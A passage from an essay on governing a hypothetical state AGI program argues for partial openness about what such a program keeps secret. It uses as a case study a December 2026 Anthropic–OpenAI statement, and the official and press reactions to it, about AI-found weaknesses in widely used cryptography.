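Weights and training methods would stay secret. Scientific results, such as a new drug, could be public unless they were dangerous in themselves. Methods for keeping models under control could also be public. The line between what is secret and what is public will not always be clear, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and weapon. Officials who draw that line alone will tend to withhold too much, as the testing framework suggests. The European blueprint sensibly requires staff to have a security reason for keeping information secret. An outside reviewer with a clearance could check those reasons.

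The main weakness is that the information kept secret is also what people would most need to judge the program. Voters who knew an AGI program's budget and purpose, but not what its models could do, would be in much the same position as the public during the hydrogen bomb decision. They would have to rely on a few legislators and auditors with clearances, who might become advocates for the program, as critics say the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. Giving access to several bodies, including some that gain nothing if the program grows, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

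Partial openness would still be a large improvement on the wartime bomb project. Congress would have voted for the program knowing what it was, and could end it.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI gave a small example of partial openness on 5 December 2026, when they announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), says that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards of NIST, the federal standards agency. Both companies also set a public deadline to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

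They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when".

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail how researchers had used a model to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company withheld details only when they might do harm, and a partly open program would have to treat its results the same way.

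The December announcement gave people something to act on, since a bank can start replacing its encryption without knowing how an attack works. The companies also argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research too.

However, outsiders could not judge how serious the danger was, and the official warnings three days earlier had not helped. The National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", but a statement it issued with two other agencies the same day found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reported that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled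 markets. Bitcoin's signatures depend on elliptic-curve mathematics, and its owners still did not know whether the weaknesses affected it.

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and also saw no immediate threat. A check by a second government is better than none. But Britain is a close ally of the US, and two companies and the officials they consulted decided what the public would learn, without a decision by Congress or a court.

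The disclosure also revealed to researchers elsewhere that such weaknesses exist and that an AI model can find them, which may encourage them to look. The companies could accept this risk because a replacement for the vulnerable cryptography already existed. A program that announced its newest model could do something dangerous might have no comparable fix to recommend.
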